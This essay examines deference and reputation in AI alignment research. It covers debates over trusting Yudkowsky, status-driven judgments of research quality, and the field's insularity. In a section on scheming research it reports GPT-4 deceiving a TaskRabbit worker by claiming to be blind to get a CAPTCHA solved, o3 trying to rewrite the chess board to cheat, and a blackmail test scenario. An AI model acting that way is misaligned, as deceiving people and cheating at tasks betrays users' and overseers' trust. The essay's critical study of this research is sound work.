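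That may be right, but the case is weaker than it looks. A big reaction shows that people paid attention to the essay, but people also respond to essays that alarm them or that they disagree with. Garfinkel does not say how many readers changed their estimates. Some already knew Yudkowsky's arguments from two decades of his writing, and may have learned from the essay only that he had become more pessimistic. Readers who did not know the arguments had some reason to go by his confidence, though they may have given it too much weight.

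Garfinkel also called his own main claim "importantly under-supported", because he had listed Yudkowsky's errors without properly weighing them against his contributions. He said he should have explained that he picked the examples that came to mind, after earlier reading had left him with a poor impression of the record. After comments from Habryka and the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, he was ready to drop one example, about an argument from theorems of rational choice to the behavior of future AI systems. He still thought the record showed a bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions. He also argued that Yudkowsky's large influence was no reason to defer to him, since Yudkowsky's judgment would be exactly as reliable if he had never published and a freak magnetic storm had put the same ideas into people's heads.

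### Deferring on ideas or on probabilities

The most popular criticism came from Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, who downvoted the post. He agreed that people gave Yudkowsky's views too much weight in some respects and that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident. But he thought a mixed record was "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, since researchers without one have mostly avoided making big claims. He argued that if readers punish bold mistakes, they will end up trusting cautious people, who may be repeating what others think, and people with original ideas will lose influence.

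Ngo mainly argued that deference is most useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and much less useful for setting exact probabilities. He wanted Yudkowsky's reputation to strongly influence which ideas people consider, but to have less influence on how likely they think those ideas are. He also argued that the effective altruism community had moved strongly in Yudkowsky's direction over the past decade, which he found more compelling than anything in Garfinkel's list. But if people moved because they deferred to Yudkowsky, their agreement is not independent evidence that he was right.

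Garfinkel replied that someone can be an innovative thinker without having reliable probabilities. In his later reflections, he compared Yudkowsky to the first person to take the COVID-19 lab leak theory seriously, who is not necessarily the best judge of whether it is true.

Shah objected that Ngo was thinking like a researcher. People who have to make decisions, such as funders choosing between AI safety and pandemic prevention, need the numbers. Work to stop a pandemic from causing human extinction only matters if AI does not cause it first, so

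value of the work = value if there were no AI risk × (1 − probability that AI causes extinction)

The work keeps half its value at a probability of 50%, a twentieth at 95%, and one ten-thousandth at 99.99%. Shah had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky's estimate was 99.99%, but Ngo and others guessed that it was nearer 95%. Even at 95%, a funder who adopted Yudkowsky's estimate would value the work at a tenth of what a funder who said 50% would.

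Ngo answered that nobody should adopt Yudkowsky's number as it stands. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind his research agenda and everyone else gives them 10%. A reader who thinks Yudkowsky is twice as confident as he should be can cut his figure to 45% and give it 30% of the weight, which gives 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%. Treating him as one researcher among many would leave the estimate near 10%. The extra weight makes the agenda look about twice as promising, which Ngo considered a small difference next to the other uncertainties in funding alignment work. Shah was unconvinced because the calculation leaves out disagreement about how useful a project would be, and people sometimes differ on that by a factor of a hundred or more.

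A few weeks later, Ngo (2022), in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, set out a fuller theory. He proposed that people defer to advisers' recommendations instead of their separate probabilities, because averaging the probabilities can produce a view that no adviser holds. His example was a student thinking of applying to MIT. With invented numbers, one adviser might give the student a 90% chance of getting in and a 20% chance of being happy there, while another gives 10% and 80%. The first adviser's chance of the student both getting in and being happy is 18%, and the second's is 8%. Averaging the advisers' probabilities gives 50% for each outcome and 25% for the two together, which is higher than either adviser's estimate. Both advisers would have recommended not putting much effort into applying.

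Under Ngo's approach, the student or funder gives each adviser a share of influence, and the advisers in effect bargain, each getting their way on the decisions they care about most. He hoped this would discourage cycles in which people defer to one another's opinions. He conceded that advice is harder to score than predictions, since people rarely see how the advice they did not follow would have turned out.

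Shah pointed out that the size of each share still matters. Cutting Yudkowsky's share from 50% to 30% would move a fifth of a person's resources elsewhere, and Garfinkel's post was about how big that share should be. Neither side wanted readers to ignore who was speaking, but they disagreed about which parts of a person's record should count. Nobody in the exchange had data on how much weight readers gave Yudkowsky.

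### When approval defines good research

Garfinkel could check Yudkowsky's early forecasts because they had dates, but most alignment research can't be tested this way yet. In *How do we know that "good research" is good?*, Ruby (2024), a member of the LessWrong team, points out that nobody has aligned a superintelligent AI, so calling a piece of alignment research good is a prediction that it will help. Ruby argues that the field settles on these predictions through a process like PageRank, Google's method of ranking a web page highly if other highly ranked pages link to it.

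In Ruby's account, everyone starts with an equal say. Researchers whose work others rate highly gain respect, which gives their own ratings more weight in the next round, and so on. The weights eventually satisfy

weight of a researcher = sum over everyone else of (their weight × the share of their approval that goes to this researcher)

In an invented example, a field has one established researcher and two newcomers. The established researcher divides approval evenly between the newcomers, and each newcomer gives three-quarters to the established researcher and a quarter to the other newcomer. Everyone begins with a third of the weight, but the established researcher ends up with three-sevenths, or about 43%. The result is the same whether the newcomers studied the work or only recognized the name, because the formula has no term for research quality.

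Ruby thinks this may be the best system available when nobody can test the research, provided that people contribute their own judgments. It gets worse as popularity and deference replace them. Since nobody in a fast-growing field has time to read everything, Ruby expects name recognition to entrench the leading figures. Early researchers also had an advantage, because equally good work was easier to notice when there was less to read.

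One commenter rejected the idea that approval has to work this way. If everyone multiplies 67 by 23, they will mostly agree, and anyone who disagrees can ask for the working and be convinced by it, so no one needs a reputation. The commenter thought alignment researchers should also settle disputes by arguing about their reasons, and called reliance on approval "a failure mode". Ruby accepted the example but doubted that it extended to anything as hard as alignment. Another commenter thought Ruby's term was too broad because it covered both the agreement a healthy field reaches through careful thinking and the agreement a bad field reaches through reputation.

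Raters in *TASTE* agreed at close to chance levels, which supports Ruby's view that the work is hard to judge. But discussion raised their agreement, at least where they were confident, so the commenter's method seems to work to some extent.

One LessWrong user wrote that if researchers cannot assess alignment work well, high-status researchers will decide what counts as good, and newcomers will gain status by doing that kind of work and sharing those researchers' beliefs. The comment quoted Turner, who reported several conversations in which he seemed to persuade someone that one claim was true and that it implied a second, unpopular claim, but the person still rejected the second. Turner gave this only medium confidence. His listeners may have been conforming, but someone who finds a conclusion implausible can also reasonably reconsider the premises.

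The same user suggested competitions in which judges compare anonymized proposals, so that winners would earn their status on merit. Anonymity would stop judges from favoring well-known names, but they would still disagree a lot, so some of the status would depend on luck. Another user replied that a status hierarchy is fine even if it is partly wrong, because people need prestige as a reward for useful work.

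### How newcomers learn

Some researchers think alignment would be worse off with less deference. MATS is a training program that pairs early-career researchers with mentors. In a discussion of whether its trainees deferred too much, one LessWrong user argued that many naive views come from too little deference, because beginners learn from other beginners instead of from experienced people. The user added that anyone who believes the field has made progress should expect its experienced members to have something to teach.

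A reply from someone at MATS accepted that the field would fill with overconfident beginners repeating the same basic mistakes if nobody learned how experts think, but would get stuck with its existing approaches if everyone adopted the experts' views. MATS therefore selects people partly for their ability to absorb a mentor's way of thinking, then sets up debates in which they examine their assumptions. It generally does not take people without a mentor. MATS has an interest in presenting mentors as valuable, and the reply contains no evidence that the debates work.

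By Goldman's formula, a student's agreement with a mentor adds evidence if the student has worked through the mentor's reasons, but not if the student has only adopted the conclusions. Both kinds of student sound alike when they state their views, so a reader of their posts would not know whose agreement to count as further evidence.

Newcomers may also see more deference than there is. One EA Forum user listed criticisms of several prominent people, with the names removed, and explained that such opinions rarely become public because they are often half-formed, hard to justify briefly and discouraging to hear. The user worried that newcomers would conclude that the community worships its leaders and then copy the attitude. If the user is right, public praise is a poor measure of how much experienced people defer, though it may still influence newcomers.

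### A small and connected field

A late 2025 Transformer article on AI safety's insularity describes a field in which funders, laboratory staff and non-profit researchers live and work in a few cities and are often friends, former colleagues or partners. Alex Altair, who runs a small research team called Dovetail, told Transformer that hiring is "just so much easier" when someone he knows applies, whereas he has to vet a stranger. This is a first-hand report of in-group trust, but it concerns hiring, where checking a stranger takes time, and Altair did not claim that people he knows are better.

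Many of the same people are connected through funding. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder with ties to effective altruism, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. The outlet therefore has a reason to be lenient toward the network, which makes its criticism somewhat more believable.

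Some researchers see little need for outside readers. In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor now at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing at machine learning conferences. The reasons included already working with everyone they wanted to talk to, not knowing how to write such papers, and being too busy. A group that talks mainly to itself can judge its members' work knowledgeably, but its members will tend to share blind spots.

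The article's clearest example of a leading organization's influence is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the internal parts of a neural network compute. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and blamed "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". Hendrycks has a stake in the debate, because he helped develop a competing approach that studies a network's overall representations instead of its parts.

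Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, gave a more ordinary explanation in a 2024 paper. Students need advisers and funders need people to fund, so academics who already did similar work had good reasons to adopt the label. The two explanations overlap, since both involve grantmakers, but a student who joins because an adviser has a grant isn't necessarily deferring to Anthropic's opinion. Separating them would require checking whether the topic grew as fast among researchers who had no access to the money. Google DeepMind scaled back some of its work on mechanistic interpretability in the week the article appeared, so Anthropic's standing was not enough to keep every laboratory committed to it.

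### Scheming and the talking apes

Transformer took its strongest warning about groupthink from a 2025 paper by Summerfield, Luettgau and ten colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute. *Lessons from a Chimp* compares research on whether AI systems scheme, meaning covertly and strategically pursue misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

Attempts to teach apes sign language began well. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Other researchers reported similar results. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every interaction between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim. Nim's "sentence" of 16 signs was a repeated request for an orange, with no grammar. Terrace had hoped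 for the opposite result. When he published, funders withdrew from the field.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar conditions in research on scheming. They write that the papers come mostly from "a small set of overlapping authors" in a tight-knit community that has argued that AI with human-level or greater abilities could arrive soon. They conclude that bias and groupthink are a constant risk. They add that, as far as they could see, none of the articles they cited as evidence of scheming had gone through formal peer review.

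Summerfield and colleagues make this claim about authors' motives without counting shared authors or comparing the field with other young fields, many of which are also small. The claim suggests why errors might survive, since the people most likely to read and vouch for a paper would share its authors' expectations. It does not show that readers believed the papers because of who wrote them.

Summerfield and colleagues' criticisms of the methods are more useful, and readers can check them without knowing any names. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 hired a worker on the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. According to Summerfield and colleagues, people who repeat this well-known example of AI deception often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. In another study, OpenAI's o3 tried to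 rewrite the board in 74% of its chess games, which supports a claim of cheating. But the study also counted moves that were only unexpected, and those could be bad chess.

A researcher who had worked on four of the criticized papers, and who accepted some responsibility for starting this kind of work, replied on LessWrong. The researcher welcomed the paper and agreed that studies of how often a model would misbehave need proper controls, but argued that other studies only try to show that a failure is possible, for which a single example can be enough. The researcher also denied that one team had "admitted" in an appendix that its blackmail scenario was contrived, saying the team had stated this prominently throughout. The researcher disagreed most sharply about describing models as having beliefs and goals, which they considered the most accurate language available. They did not address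 the charge about overlapping authors.

Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are?* presents underestimating animal minds as the main error in the history of animal research. Scientists who wanted to be rigorous and feared treating animals as human long refused to explain behavior by beliefs or intentions. Later work found complex thinking in apes, crows, octopuses and honey bees. A community can share a bias toward denial as easily as one toward belief, so knowing that its members are close does not tell a reader which way they are wrong.

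### Laboratories' own results

The same difficulty arises in deciding how much to trust a company's safety research. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that staff faced "a much, much lower bar" for publishing claims about AI's benefits than for discussing its downsides. If this is accurate, outsiders see a biased sample even when every published result is sound. As a hypothetical example, if a company ran ten studies, five reassuring and five worrying, and published four of the reassuring ones and two of the worrying ones, readers would see twice as many reassuring results as worrying ones.

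Summerfield and colleagues, by contrast, suspect safety researchers of reading too much dangerous behavior into their results, and some of the papers they criticize came from AI companies. Transformer also argues that company leaders gain from warning about catastrophe, because they can present themselves as the responsible builders. A researcher's fear of AI and an employer's fear of bad publicity could therefore bias a paper in opposite directions. A laboratory's name is a good reason to ask what it left out and how it ran its controls, but a poor guide to whether a particular finding is too alarming or too comforting.

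### When an alignment author's name counts for less

An author whose name persuades readers on LessWrong may have no reputation, or a bad one, at a machine learning conference. Krueger told Transformer that, until recently, most academics saw people worried about extinction from AI as "very fringe". Saphra compared the reaction to suspicion of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

Vael Gates and Collin Burns came close to testing this in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates, 2022). They showed introductory texts and a talk about AI safety to about 28 researchers, chosen at random from those who had published at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR in 2021. The researchers rated each item from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

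The machine learning researchers in Gates and Burns's study most preferred a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor. A talk by Gates and an article by Sam Bowman, another machine learning researcher, came next, followed by pieces by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, both then at Open Philanthropy, were the least popular, although Gates and Burns say that people in effective altruism like them. One recurring complaint was that participants wanted to hear from AI researchers.

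This resembles prestige bias with a different set of prestigious people, but the study cannot confirm it because Gates and Burns did not vary the authors' names or compare authors whom respondents recognized with authors they did not. The texts also made different claims. Several commenters noticed that Steinhardt's posts barely mention existential risk, while the unpopular essays address it directly, so respondents may have preferred the milder message. Respondents also complained about philosophical and speculative writing, which they could have disliked whoever wrote it.

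The ranking doesn't closely follow fame either. Russell was probably the best-known author on the list but ranked in the middle. Gates was not an AI researcher but tied for second with a talk about what AI researchers think, which may have suited the audience. The respondents also knew that Gates was running the survey and had not yet paid them, although Gates found them quite willing to criticize. With so few respondents, neighboring places could easily have swapped in a second study.

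A commenter suggested a better test, putting the names of eminent machine learning researchers on essays such as Cotra's without changing the texts. Gates agreed that status and apparent expertise probably mattered a good deal, but doubted there would be enough time, money or access to researchers to run the test.
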